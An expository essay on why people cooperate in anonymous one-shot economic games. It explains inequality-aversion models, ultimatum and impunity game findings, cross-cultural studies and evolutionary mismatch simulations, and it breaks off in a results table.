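# Why people cooperate in anonymous one-shot encounters, and whether an AI would inherit the disposition

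## The games, and what "one-shot" and "anonymous" rule out

Economic games are laboratory experiments in which people make choices that decide how much money they and other participants take home. Psychologists were using them by the 1950s, and researchers across the social sciences now use them to measure how much people will give up for others. Many people will hand over money, pay into a common pot or repay a favour even when they cannot identify the other participants, will never deal with them again, and cannot be rewarded or punished for their choice.

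Researchers disagree about why people cooperate in anonymous one-shot games. One explanation is that people value fairness for its own sake and act on it whether or not they benefit. Another is that humans acquired their cooperative tendencies when they met the same people repeatedly, and the tendencies still operate where no repayment is possible. A third is that many players misunderstand the game, and experimenters mistake their errors for kindness. The dispute bears on how far cooperation among strangers can extend and, more recently, on whether an AI that learned its dispositions from humans would have learned this one too.

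Each account tries to explain why players act differently from a purely self-interested player, meaning one who wants more money for herself and cares about nothing else. Game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, does not assume that players are selfish. As Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) point out in *Economic Games*, a guide to the method, a player who gives up money to raise someone else's income can be rational if she prefers that outcome. They use the selfish player as a benchmark. When behaviour departs from it, they conclude either that the player responded irrationally or that she cares about what other people get. Much of the argument is over which of these conclusions is correct.

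### The five games

In the **dictator game**, one player receives a sum of money, *e*, and decides how much of it, *g*, to give to a second player, the recipient, who has no say. The dictator keeps *e* − *g*, so a self-interested dictator gives nothing. In experiments, dictators give away 28% on average, a figure cited in *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023). Because only one player makes a decision, *Incentivization matters* (Grech, Nax and Soos, 2022) calls it "not even a game, strictly speaking".

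Laboratories run the dictator game in different ways. Grech and colleagues reviewed 445 treatments from earlier studies. In 383 of them, half the participants only gave and the other half only received. In 31, everybody did both, and in 24, everybody made a decision before a random draw settled whose decisions would count. Giving was about five percentage points lower where everybody did both, other features held equal. Players who also stand to receive have reason to wonder what the others are giving, so those versions are a less pure measure of generosity.

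In the **ultimatum game**, a proposer offers a division of a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, both get nothing. A self-interested responder accepts any amount above zero, so a self-interested proposer who foresees this offers the smallest unit of money available, or zero if he expects her to accept even that. Actual proposers offer around 40%, but that alone does not show they are generous, because a selfish proposer who fears rejection would also offer a good share. Rejections are easier to interpret, because rejecting a positive offer costs the responder money that she cannot recover through later games with the same partner.

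In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In an example from Thielmann and colleagues, mutual cooperation gives each player 5 and mutual defection gives each 3. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator 1. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (7 instead of 5 against a cooperator, 3 instead of 1 against a defector), so game theorists call it the dominant choice. Two self-interested players therefore both defect and get a total of 6, when they could have had 10.

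About half of players cooperate anyway, according to a meta-analysis that Thielmann and colleagues report, but the rate ranges from 5% to 97% across studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular experiment. Players who defect aren't necessarily selfish, since someone who would gladly cooperate with a cooperator may defect because she expects her partner to defect.

The **public goods game** extends the same conflict to a group. Each player holds some tokens and decides in private how many to put into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the contributions and divides the result equally among everybody, contributors or not. A common set-up, which Fehr and Gächter (1999) used in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, has four players with 20 tokens each, and every token in the project pays 0.4 to each of the four. A player who contributes *g* tokens earns

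20 − *g* + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

Putting in one more token costs the player that token and brings back 0.4, a net loss of 0.6. Meanwhile the other three gain 0.4 each, or 1.2 together, so the group as a whole comes out 0.6 ahead. For a self-interested player the sum has the same answer at every level of contribution, and she contributes nothing. Pfattheicher and Keller (2014), in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, work the example through. If all four contribute everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one keeps her 20 tokens while the others contribute theirs, the project holds 60 and pays 24 to each. The three contributors end with 24, and the lone free rider ends with 44. The same formula fills in the remaining cases:

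| One player's choice | Other three contribute everything | Other three contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes all 20 tokens | 32 | 8 |
| Keeps all 20 tokens | 44 | 20 |

In both columns, a player earns 12 tokens more by free riding than by contributing. Yet each player ends with 32 tokens if all four contribute and 20 if all four free ride. A prisoner's dilemma is the same game with two players and two choices.

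Finally, the **trust game** splits cooperation into two steps. One player, the trustor, decides how much of her money to send to another, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies the transfer, usually by three, and the trustee then chooses how much to return. With a multiplier of three, a trustor who starts with *e*, sends *g* and gets back *r* ends with *e* − *g* + *r*, and the trustee ends with his own starting money plus 3*g* − *r*. By backward reasoning, a self-interested trustee returns nothing, so a self-interested trustor who foresees this sends nothing.

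Thielmann and colleagues give a simplified version in which each player has two choices. If the trustor keeps her money, she ends with 3. If she sends it and the trustee shares, each ends with 6. If he keeps everything, he ends with 12 and she ends with nothing. The trustee's position closely resembles a dictator's, except that he has the money because the other player took a risk, so he may feel that he owes her something.

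### What the design takes away

Fehr and Gächter use "one-shot" in what is now a standard sense, to mean that players have no future dealings with the same people. Some experiments do have people play only once, but this meaning doesn't require that. It does rule out repayment. A player cannot contribute today so that her partner will contribute tomorrow, and she need not fear that he will retaliate.

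The looser definition lets experimenters run many rounds, so that players can learn the game without having a shared future, by using **stranger matching**. Fehr and Gächter brought 24 people into a session and randomly reshuffled them into new groups of four in each of ten rounds. The chance of landing with the same three people in the next round is about one in 1,800, but the chance of landing with at least one of them is a little over a third. The design therefore relies on players being unable to recognise one another. Fehr and Gächter also ran a stricter version, perfect stranger matching, in which nobody met the same person twice. Pfattheicher and Keller told their participants that they would never meet the same person twice, to exclude repayment as a motive.

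**Anonymity** removes reputation among the players, which takes more than withholding names. When a group stays together for several rounds and each player sees the others' contributions on a screen, players can recognize one another by a fixed position in the list. Fehr and Gächter therefore shuffled the order every round, so that nobody could connect a player's contribution in one round with that player's contribution in the next.

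In an ordinary session, the person who pays the participants can still usually work out who did what, so players may give to avoid looking mean to the experimenter. A **double-blind** procedure also prevents the experimenter from linking choices to people, for example by having players return unmarked envelopes. How much difference this makes is uncertain. Double-blind procedures had no significant effect on dictator giving across the treatments that Grech and colleagues re-analysed, but this is a comparison between different experiments, and they warn that laboratories vary in details it cannot capture.

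### What remains

Some influences remain even when all this is removed. The player still knows what she did, and if she thinks of herself as decent, she may pay a little to keep thinking so, even with no audience.

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) propose that people play generously because they bring social norms into the laboratory, and that players differ because some are more sensitive to norms than others. They measured this sensitivity with a paid task and found that it was related to how people played public goods, trust, dictator and ultimatum games. On this view, a player treats even an anonymous one-shot game as an instance of something familiar, such as sharing or chipping in, and behaves accordingly.

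Making a game anonymous and one-shot doesn't rule out misunderstanding either. In a dictator or public goods game, the selfish choice is zero, the lowest number the rules allow, so a confused selfish player can only err by giving more. Selfish people who picked numbers at random would contribute a positive amount on average and look like altruists.

Guesses about the purpose of the study may also influence players. When an experimenter gives someone ten dollars and asks how much she would like to pass to a stranger, the question suggests that she is expected to pass something. She may want to meet that expectation even if nobody can identify her. Players may also doubt the promise of anonymity, and procedures meant to protect it can do little for players who don't believe in them.

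### Present motive and origin

"Why did she give?" combines two questions. The first is what motive drives the act now, such as a wish for equality, guilt, fear of being found out, or a mistaken belief that giving will benefit her. The second is what process gave her that motive, whether evolution, upbringing, or years of dealing with colleagues and neighbours. Biologists call these proximate and ultimate causes. For example, people eat sweet things because they like the taste, and on the usual evolutionary account they like the taste because sugar gave their ancestors calories. That origin does not make the liking any less real, and people still like sweeteners that contain no calories.

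Economists' vocabulary can hide the difference between what people prefer and how they came to prefer it. In *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games*, Camerer and Fehr (2004) explain that economists use "preferences" for the choices people make among things they value, and "social preferences" for how people rank different allocations of money between themselves and others. Such a ranking describes what someone will choose but not how the ranking came about, which Thielmann and colleagues treat as a separate issue.

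A motive is internalised if a person holds it for its own sake and acts on it without expecting a reward or penalty. Such a motive can still exist because of reciprocity. Suppose a trustee sends back half the money because keeping it would feel like theft. His ancestors may have acquired that feeling because people who repaid favours found partners again. The feeling and this history are compatible, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

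The claim that one-shot cooperation is misplaced reciprocity can therefore mean two things. It may mean that the player acts as though her partner could repay her, because some part of her has not registered that he cannot. That is a kind of error, and it competes directly with internalised fairness as an explanation of her motive. Or it may mean that she knows the game ends here and wants to cooperate anyway, because past repayment shaped what humans want. This second claim is about the origin of her motive, and someone who believes in internalised fairness can fully accept it.

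### Three tests

Questions about present motive at least yield to experiment. Three tests do most of the work, and none of them settles the matter alone.

If people give for the sake of reputation or the experimenter's good opinion, they should give less as privacy increases. The best test changes privacy and nothing else. Experimenters can also add scrutiny instead. *Does eye-tracking have an effect on economic behavior?* (2021) recorded some participants' eye movements during a public goods game, on the reasoning that people who want to seem cooperative would contribute more when observed. Contributions did not differ. This is only modest evidence against a large effect of scrutiny, because people in a laboratory may already feel observed without eye-tracking. Even if people kept giving in private, that would not prove they had internalised a motive to cooperate, because an unthinking habit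 would also persist.

**Does it survive when the player understands the game and has experience of it?** Confusion should clear up with better instructions, comprehension questions and practice. A habit from daily life might also wear off, though more slowly. But experience teaches players about each other as well as about the rules. By the final round of Fehr and Gächter's sessions without punishment, between 53% and 75% of players contributed nothing. Some of them may have only just worked out that free riding pays. Others may have understood from the start, hoped that the group would cooperate, and stopped contributing when it did not. Average contributions would fall in both cases, so the test also needs to check what players understood and what they expected of others.

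**Does cooperation survive when it costs more?** A player who values other people's income should still give less as giving becomes more expensive, so some decline is expected even if the motive is real. Only a collapse at modest prices would suggest that the player cared little about others. Experimenters often vary the price in public goods games by changing the return on each token, and contributions reliably rise with the return. Goeree and colleagues (2002) point out that this changes both the cost to the contributor and the benefit to the others. In the four-player example, raising the return from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts the contributor's loss on each token from 0.6 to 0.4, but it also raises the other three players' combined gain from 1.2 to 1.8. A player might contribute more because giving became cheaper or because it did more good. Goeree and colleagues therefore separate the return that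 a contributor gets from her own token from the return it brings to the others, so that an experimenter can raise the cost of giving while holding its benefit fixed.

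## The view that people have internalised fairness, and the ultimatum game

Some economists think that a player who gives money to a stranger in a one-shot game, or gives up money to punish one, generally knows she will get nothing back. They think she does it because she cares how the money is divided and how people treat each other. Ernst Fehr of the University of Zurich has done much to develop this view, along with the economists Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter, Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich.

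In *Social Preferences*, a review of three decades of research, Fehr and Charness (2024) argue by elimination. They point out that anonymous one-shot games rule out repayment and reputation as motives and that the choice that earns the most money is easy to find, yet many people depart from it in several quite different games. Dictators give money away, trustees send money back, and players in the role of workers put in costly effort when an employer pays them more than he has to. Bystanders who have watched a dictator treat someone else badly will pay to reduce the dictator's earnings. Fehr and Charness conclude that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference and that purely self-interested people are a minority.

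### Strong reciprocity and learned norms

A strong reciprocator repays kindness and punishes unfairness even when doing so leaves her worse off and she cannot expect to gain from it later. Ordinary reciprocity is an exchange of favours over time, so it stops being worthwhile at the last meeting, but a strong reciprocator behaves the same way then as she did at the first. The standard example is a responder in the ultimatum game who rejects an offer of a fifth of the pot. If the pot is $10, she gives up $2 to deny $8 to someone she will never deal with again.

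Evolution ought to work against people who reject a $2 offer, since those who accept it end up better off. Henrich, Bowles, Gintis and others answer with gene-culture coevolution, the idea that what people learned from one another changed which genes did well. People learn rules about sharing, hunting and fighting from those around them, and neighbouring groups settle on different rules. Groups whose rules sustained cooperation grew, outlasted their rivals or attracted imitators (the next section covers simulations of this). Within such a group, people who broke the rules lost friends, mates and protection. Those who learned the rules quickly, and felt shame at breaking them and anger when others did, avoided these losses and left more descendants. Over many generations, humans came to internalise norms readily.

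On this view, children are born ready to absorb whatever rule their community upholds, so they need no inborn taste for equal splits. As adults they follow the rule without working out each time whether it benefits them, even in a laboratory. If this is right, behaviour in the games should vary from place to place with the local rules.

The account makes one claim about people's motives and another about how those motives originated, and one-shot generosity is much better evidence for the first. Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012) point out in *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* that rival evolutionary theories also predict this generosity, so they looked for situations where the theories' predictions differ. If punishment evolved to uphold group norms, people should punish a partner who has a record of cheating others, and should also refuse to cooperate with him. In two experiments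 with 93 and 119 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, participants used a partner's record mainly to avoid being cheated themselves. They also cooperated more with defectors they had punished than with those they had not, as though punishment were a way of demanding better treatment.

These results count against the idea that people punish on the group's behalf. They are weaker evidence about one-shot games, because the participants could cooperate with the same partner after punishing him, whereas a responder who rejects an offer in a one-shot ultimatum game has no further dealings with the proposer.

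### A formula for disliking inequality

The claim that people care about fairness is too vague to test until someone states how much they care. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a formula that became the standard one. Suppose a player ends up with *x* and the other player with *y*. The value she places on this outcome, her utility, is

*U* = *x* − *a* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *b* × max(*x* − *y*, 0).

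The first term is her own money. The second includes max(*y* − *x*, 0), which is the gap between them when she is behind and zero otherwise, and *a* is how much each dollar of that gap bothers her. The last term does the same for when she is ahead, with *b* as how much each dollar of her lead bothers her. A selfish player has *a* = *b* = 0. In a larger group, she compares herself with each of the others and averages the gaps, but ignores inequality among them.

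Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so *b* is never larger than *a*. They also assume that *b* is at least 0 but less than 1, because someone with *b* = 1 would be willing to burn a dollar just to shrink her lead by a dollar, which they find implausible. They put no upper limit on *a*.

The responder's rule in the ultimatum game follows in a few lines. Set the pot at 1 and suppose the proposer offers her a share *s* of less than half. If she accepts, she gets *s*, he gets 1 − *s*, and she is behind by 1 − 2*s*. Her utility is *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*). If she rejects, both get nothing, there is no gap, and her utility is zero. She therefore rejects when

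*s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*) < 0, which rearranges to *s* < *a*/(1 + 2*a*).

With *a* = 1, the threshold is one third. A responder offered $3 out of $10 values acceptance at 3 − 4 = −1 and rejects the offer. If she is offered $4, she values acceptance at 4 − 2 = 2 and accepts. As *a* grows, the threshold rises towards one half but never reaches it. She always accepts half or more, because with *b* below 1 the extra money outweighs her discomfort at being ahead.

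The dictator's decision depends on *b* alone. Each dollar he gives away narrows the gap by two, because he loses one and the recipient gains one. That is worth 2*b* to him, so he gives the dollar only if *b* is above one half. The same is true of every dollar until the two have equal amounts. A dictator with *b* above one half therefore gives exactly half, and one with *b* below one half gives nothing. Only a dictator with *b* exactly one half might give an amount in between.

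In one dictator experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 20% gave nothing, 20% gave half and 60% gave some amount in between. They accept that this refutes their prediction that dictators give either nothing or half. They suggest that people's dislike of being ahead grows faster than the size of their advantage, so a dictator gives until the remaining gap no longer bothers him much. Cochard and Flage derive the same prediction, but still regard the simple version of the model as a satisfactory approximation.

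### Why the same people can look selfish

The formula attracted attention because it offered an explanation for why people who behave fairly in an ultimatum game behave like hard-nosed profit-seekers in a market. In a 1991 experiment, nine proposers competed to make an offer to a single responder, who could accept or reject the highest. Within five or six rounds, the responder was taking nearly the whole pot in each of the four countries where the researchers ran the experiment.

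Fehr and Schmidt show that this happens in their model however much the proposers dislike inequality. A proposer who refuses to outbid the others can't prevent inequality, because a rival wins and he ends up with nothing, so he may as well try to be on the better side of it. Responders who compete with each other face a similar problem. In the last round of one such experiment, 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero. In a two-person ultimatum game, by contrast, the responder can impose equality by rejecting the offer.

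The same reasoning applies to public goods. In the four-player game from the last section, each token in the common project pays 0.4 to everybody. If a player expects the other three to contribute everything, keeping back one token earns her 0.6 but puts her one token ahead of each of the others, which lowers her utility by *b*. She contributes if *b* is at least 0.6. If she expects the others to keep their tokens, contributing would leave her both poorer and behind, so she keeps hers as well. She is a conditional cooperator, and one free rider may be enough to make her stop contributing.

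To get numerical predictions, Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of *a* and *b* that fitted ultimatum results and then applied it to other games. They assumed that 40% of people have *b* = 0.6 and the rest have 0.25 or less. In a typical public goods game, with four players and a return of 0.5, cooperation can hold only if all four players belong to that 40%. The chance of this is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. The model therefore predicts that almost everyone ends up contributing nothing, and 73% of players in the experiments Fehr and Schmidt reviewed did so in the final round.

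That agreement is weak support, because a population of selfish players would also contribute nothing. A public goods game in which players can pay to reduce each other's earnings is a better test, since selfish people would never pay to punish in the final round. Under the model, a randomly drawn group has a 61% chance of being able to sustain full cooperation in this game, and about 80% of players cooperated fully in the experiment. Fehr and Schmidt warn that this comparison relies on few observations. Still, it illustrates Fehr and Fischbacher's larger claim in *Why social preferences matter* (2002) that fair-minded people change the incentives of selfish ones, and so affect outcomes well beyond their own choices.

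### Offers, rejections and high stakes

The basic results of the ultimatum game are well established. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (2004) and found that proposers offered 40% of the pot on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. The rejection rate is low because few proposers make low offers. Among 875 offers that Fehr and Schmidt tabulated, 71% were between 40% and 50% of the pot and fewer than 4% were below 20%. About half of responders who face an offer below 30% reject it.

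Offers changed little when several experimenters raised the stakes, so people don't seem to make fair offers only because they have just $10 to divide. In an Indonesian experiment, players divided 200,000 rupiah, about three months' income for the participants, and 57% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the pot, compared with 66% when the pot was a fifth of that size. In an American study, raising the pot from $10 to $100 lowered the proportion of such offers from 83% to 74%. Fehr and Charness report that researchers have observed various kinds of other-regarding behaviour at stakes of up to $10,000.

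Rejections are less robust. Responders rarely receive low offers when the pot is large, so most high-stakes experiments provide little evidence of how they would respond to one. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen and colleagues used a procedure that led proposers to make frequent low offers, and much larger stakes than earlier experiments, in eight villages in Meghalaya, north-east India. As the stakes rose, responders rejected the same proportional offers less often, and the study was the first to find rejection rates approaching zero. Oosterbeek and colleagues also found fewer rejections with larger pots.

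This is a problem for the formula as it stands, because the threshold *a*/(1 + 2*a*) is a share of the pot and doesn't depend on the pot's size. It is less of a problem for the view that people care about fairness, since they can care about it and still be willing to give up only a limited amount of money for it. Turning down a fifth of $10 costs $2, while turning down a fifth of a year's wages costs more than most people would pay for any principle. But the experiment does show that rejections in ordinary laboratory games come from people who lose little money by rejecting.

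### Offers may come from fear of rejection

Fehr and Schmidt's own numbers show how much a selfish proposer would offer merely to avoid rejection, since their assumed spread of *a* determines how likely responders are to accept each offer. He can multiply that chance by the share he would keep:

| Dislike of being behind (*a*) | Proportion of responders | Smallest share they accept | Chance that such an offer succeeds | Selfish proposer's average earnings |
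|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 30% | 30% of the pot |
| 0.5 | 30% | 1/4 | 60% | 45% of the pot |
| 1 | 30% | 1/3 | 90% | 60% of the pot |
| 4 | 10% | 4/9 | 100% | 56% of the pot |

A selfish proposer does best by offering a third. So if every proposer were selfish and most responders were not, the average offer would be about 33%, compared with the actual average of 40%. On these figures, most of the average offer can be explained without generosity.

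Dictators give money even though they need not fear rejection, which suggests that generosity plays some part in proposers' offers. The averages of 40% for proposers and 28% for dictators come from different experiments, but Inaba, Inoue and colleagues (2018), in *Preference and strategy in proposer's prosocial giving in the ultimatum game*, had the same 121 Japanese students play both games with pots of 1,000 yen. The students offered about 130 yen more as proposers than they gave as dictators.

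Inaba and colleagues then added a version in which a lottery replaced half of the offers, so that a responder who received a low offer could not tell whether the proposer had chosen it. Proposers knew this, and offered about 48 yen less than in the ordinary game. They also expected fewer rejections, but this expectation did not account for the drop. Inaba and colleagues therefore conclude that proposers were acting on a social preference as well as on strategy. If so, it is an odd one. A proposer who simply wanted an equal division would have no reason to offer less because he could hide behind a lottery. A proposer who wanted to avoid looking mean would have one. (All participants played the games in the same order, so the drop may also owe something to familiarity.)

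Henrich and Henrich ran ultimatum games in two villages on Yasawa Island, Fiji, and, for comparison, with students at Emory University in Atlanta. All the students rejected offers of zero, while most of the villagers accepted them. A selfish proposer who knew his neighbours could have offered next to nothing, but the villagers still made fairly equal offers. Unless they badly misjudged one another, they had some reason other than fear of rejection.

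### Rejections may come from pride

Rejections seemed safer evidence than offers, but a responder might refuse because she wants to punish an unfair person, wants a more equal outcome, or will not accept an insult. In most ultimatum games, all three motives lead to the same choice.

The Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues used the impunity game to distinguish between these explanations. In this game the responder can refuse her share, but the proposer keeps his either way. If he offers 20 out of 100, she ends up 60 behind him if she accepts and 80 behind if she refuses. Refusing costs her money, increases the inequality and does not hurt him, so neither strong reciprocity nor the Fehr-Schmidt formula gives her a reason to do it. Under the formula, a stronger dislike of being behind gives her more reason to accept.

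In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009), Yamagishi's group reported that 30% to 40% of responders still rejected unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60% to 70% in the standard game. The rate was similar in a private version, where responders could not convey their anger to the proposer by refusing. The group proposed that anger and moral disgust make people disregard immediate consequences, and that this benefits them over a lifetime by giving them a reputation for not accepting bad treatment.

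Yamagishi also questioned whether people who reject unfair offers are especially fair themselves. Strong reciprocity combines a readiness to punish unfairness with a readiness to return kindness, so the two should go together. In *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* (2012), Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues had the same people play ultimatum, dictator and trust games and a prisoner's dilemma. They found no correlation between rejecting unfair offers and behaving generously, cooperating or repaying trust in the other games. From participants' answers to questions afterwards, they concluded that people reject low offers to avoid having an inferior status imposed on them.

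### The replies

The most direct reply to the impunity experiments is that Yamagishi's group used offers fixed in advance, or showed responders only unfair ones, so participants may have doubted that a real proposer had made them. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) used real proposers, who chose between an equal split and an 80–20 split in their own favour. The proposers did not know whether a round was an ultimatum or an impunity game, so unfair offers were equally common in both. Responders rejected 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5% in the impunity game.

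Responders also reported more anger in the impunity game, where they hardly ever rejected an offer. Buskens and colleagues recorded activity in the facial muscles people use to frown, and frowning did not predict rejection either. They conclude that people reject unfair offers when doing so has consequences for the proposer, and that anger accompanies the decision but does not cause it.

Other researchers have found much higher rejection rates than this. In *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game*, responders refused about 45% of unfair offers, though there were only 15 responders. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* reports a rejection rate well above zero in private and higher in public. Participants in the Buskens experiment played 48 rounds, half of them impunity games, and someone who would refuse one insulting offer may not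 refuse a dozen. The true rejection rate in impunity games probably depends on details like these, and nobody has established it.

But Yamagishi's own results show that consequences matter a great deal. In his experiments, people rejected offers about half as often in a version of the game where refusing could not reduce the proposer's payoff. Pride may explain the rejections that remained, but it does not readily explain why the others disappeared, since the insult was the same in both versions.

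Responders also care who is responsible for an offer. In the experiment by Inaba and colleagues, the smallest share of 1,000 yen that responders would accept was about 100 yen lower when a lottery had set the offer than when a person had. Someone who cared only about the final division would demand the same in both cases. This is evidence for reciprocity or pride, and against inequality aversion as a complete explanation. Fehr and Schmidt concede that intentions matter and say they left them out to keep their model usable in games with many players.

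The missing correlation between rejecting and giving is stronger evidence against strong reciprocity than against the formula, which doesn't require one. Rejection depends on *a* and giving on *b*, and in the model someone can detest being behind but be comfortable being ahead. But if *a* and *b* are separate, thousands of rejected offers are evidence only about *a*. They show that people will pay to avoid being treated unfairly, but not whether they will pay to avoid treating others unfairly.

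Even on Yamagishi's reading, the responders were not maximising their money. Those who refused an offer without the proposer knowing acted on an internalised motive. That motive may have been to protect their dignity, though, and people can do that without being generous to anyone.

### Fifteen small societies

If people learn their norms, players from different communities should play differently. Early comparisons between industrial countries gave mixed results. The 1991 study that included the market experiment also included ultimatum games in Israel, Japan, the United States and Yugoslavia. *Social preferences across different populations* reports that offers were highest in the United States and Yugoslavia and lowest in Israel. Rejections were also more common in the United States and Yugoslavia than in Israel and Japan, so proposers may simply have known which offers their compatriots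 would accept. Drawing on many more studies, Oosterbeek and colleagues found regional differences among responders but none among proposers. Standard scores for cultural traits explained almost none of the regional differences.

All of these players lived in states with markets, schools and police. In 2001, Henrich, Bowles, Fehr, Gintis, the economist Colin Camerer and a team of anthropologists published results from fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers who clear forest plots by burning. Average ultimatum offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Machiguenga responders hardly ever rejected even small offers. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders often rejected offers of more than half, which the Fehr-Schmidt formula rules out for any permitted value of *b*.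 The anthropologists linked these rejections to local gift-giving, in which accepting a large gift puts the receiver in debt.

Offers tended to be higher where people bought and sold more in daily life, which is called market integration, and where a family's living depended more on working with people outside the family. A Lamalera whaling crew needs many hands and has detailed rules for dividing the catch, while Machiguenga families largely provide for themselves. Where people lived seemed to matter more to how they played than individual traits such as age, sex and wealth, which explained little.

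The results make it hard to argue that a fixed human taste for equality produces offers of 40%. They also fit Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's idea that players bring social norms into the laboratory. Such norms would also shape rejections, because people base their expectations on them. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* discusses a model in which a responder rejects an offer because it is lower than she expected, not because it is unequal. In that model, the same person could accept a quarter of the pot where a quarter is the usual offer and reject it where half is.

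None of this shows that the players had internalised their rules. Someone can know a rule and follow it only because her neighbours might find out. Players may trust a promise of anonymity less in a village, where everyone knows who took part and people talk, than in a university laboratory. And if cooperating with outsiders benefits people in Lamalera's daily life, they may have learned to cooperate for that reason and carried the habit into a game where it doesn't benefit them. The theory that one-shot cooperation is a misplaced habit also predicts the link with joint work.

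The direction of cause is also uncertain. Trading with strangers may teach people to deal fairly with them, or people who already deal fairly with strangers may find it easier to trade. Fifteen societies is a small sample for telling these apart, and the field teams' procedures differed somewhat between sites. The comparisons also give no direct evidence about genes, since a specially evolved capacity for absorbing norms and an ordinary ability to learn what works locally would both produce differences between communities.

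The game itself caused part of the difficulty. An offer reflects both generosity and a guess about rejection, and in many places rejections were too rare to show what proposers should have guessed. Several members of the team returned to the field with a better design. They asked responders in advance which offers they would reject, and added a dictator game and a game in which a bystander could pay to punish. The Fijian villagers who would accept an offer of nothing, yet offered a fair share themselves, took part in these later games. Their offers are some of the better evidence that people can follow a norm of sharing even when their partners would not punish them for ignoring it.

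## The view that one-shot cooperation is reciprocity out of place

People may learn from their group to share with partners who could not punish them, as Henrich and his colleagues think. Evolutionary psychologists argue instead that natural selection equipped people to trade favours with partners they would meet again, and that this is enough to make people generous even when no second meeting will follow. The best-known defenders of this view are Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, their colleagues Andrew Delton and Max Krasnow, and Edward Hagen and Peter Hammerstein.

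Proponents call this an **evolutionary mismatch**, meaning that a tendency which served our ancestors well misfires in conditions they rarely met. Critics call it the "big mistake" hypothesis. In their review of the debate, *Why humans might help strangers*, Raihani and Bshary (2015) compare it to phobias, which people develop more readily for snakes and spiders than for cars, though cars are far more dangerous to them today. In the simplest form of the hypothesis, our ancestors lived in small groups of relatives and long-term partners, where no encounter was ever truly anonymous or one-shot, so they never needed a separate way of behaving for such encounters.

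Krasnow and Delton (2016) apply the idea to tipping in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* A traveller tips a waiter in a foreign town she never plans to revisit. He isn't a relative, he will have no chance to return the favour, and nobody she knows is watching. Krasnow and Delton see no need for a new theory of evolution to explain the tip. Natural selection favoured generosity because generosity started beneficial relationships, but selection could only build minds that respond to imperfect signs of whether a relationship is likely. Those minds can be generous when no relationship follows, just as men can be attracted to women who are taking contraceptives.

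### Two mistakes with different costs

The more careful version of the argument requires only that people could not be sure which meetings were one-shot, not that one-shot meetings were absent from the past. A person who cooperates with a partner she never sees again wastes one favour, but if she cheats a partner she turns out to see every week, she may lose years of mutual help. If she can't avoid both mistakes, she does better to err on the side of cooperating.

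To put the argument in numbers, suppose that cooperating costs a player *c* and gives her partner a larger benefit *b*. There is a chance *p* that the two will keep meeting, for *n* rounds in all. The partner plays **tit-for-tat**, cooperating in the first round and then copying her previous move.

If the relationship lasts, cooperating throughout earns her *n*(*b* − *c*). Defecting throughout earns her *b* in the first round and nothing afterwards. If they never meet again, cooperating costs her *c*, whatever he does. She therefore does better to cooperate when

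*p*[*n*(*b* − *c*) − *b*] > (1 − *p*)*c*.

Suppose *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *n* = 10. She loses 20 − 3 = 17 if she mistakes a lasting relationship for a single meeting, and 1 if she makes the opposite mistake. If the chance of a lasting relationship is 16%, cooperating has an expected gain of 0.16 × 17 = 2.72 and an expected loss of 0.84. At 7%, the gain is 1.19 and the loss 0.93, so she should still cooperate, though only just. She breaks even at one chance in 18, or about 5.6%.

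This assumes the partner is certain to cooperate at the start. If the probability is only *q*, the condition becomes *pq*(*n* − 1)(*b* − *c*) > *c*. In the example, a player with a 16% chance of a lasting relationship needs *q* above about 35%, and one with a 7% chance needs it above about 80%.

### The simulation

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) tested the argument in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, using a computer model of natural selection. Each simulated population had 500 agents, and the program took it through 10,000 generations. In each generation:

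1. The program sorted the agents into pairs and assigned each pair at random to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma or a repeated one.
2. Each agent saw a number, the cue, that summed up everything about the partner and the situation suggesting whether they would meet again. Cues tended to be higher in repeated games, but the two ranges overlapped, so no cue was conclusive.
3. Each agent combined the cue with the true proportion of one-shot games, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It then believed whichever was more likely.
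4. Each agent looked up an inherited number, its probability of cooperating when it believed the game was one-shot. (It had another for games it believed were repeated.) If it cooperated, it played tit-for-tat. If it defected, it defected in every round.
5. Agents reproduced in proportion to what they had earned, and their offspring inherited their two numbers with occasional small mutations.

Agents in the first generation almost never cooperated when they believed a game was one-shot. Selection would have kept this policy if it were the best one. In the runs below, half the games were one-shot, *b* was 3 and *c* was 1. The first two columns describe the conditions, the next two apply the inequality, and the last shows how often agents evolved to cooperate when they believed a game was one-shot.

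| Chance that a "one-shot" belief is wrong | Average length of a repeated game | Expected gain from cooperating | Expected cost | Evolved rate of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 rounds | 1.12 | 0.84 | 87% |
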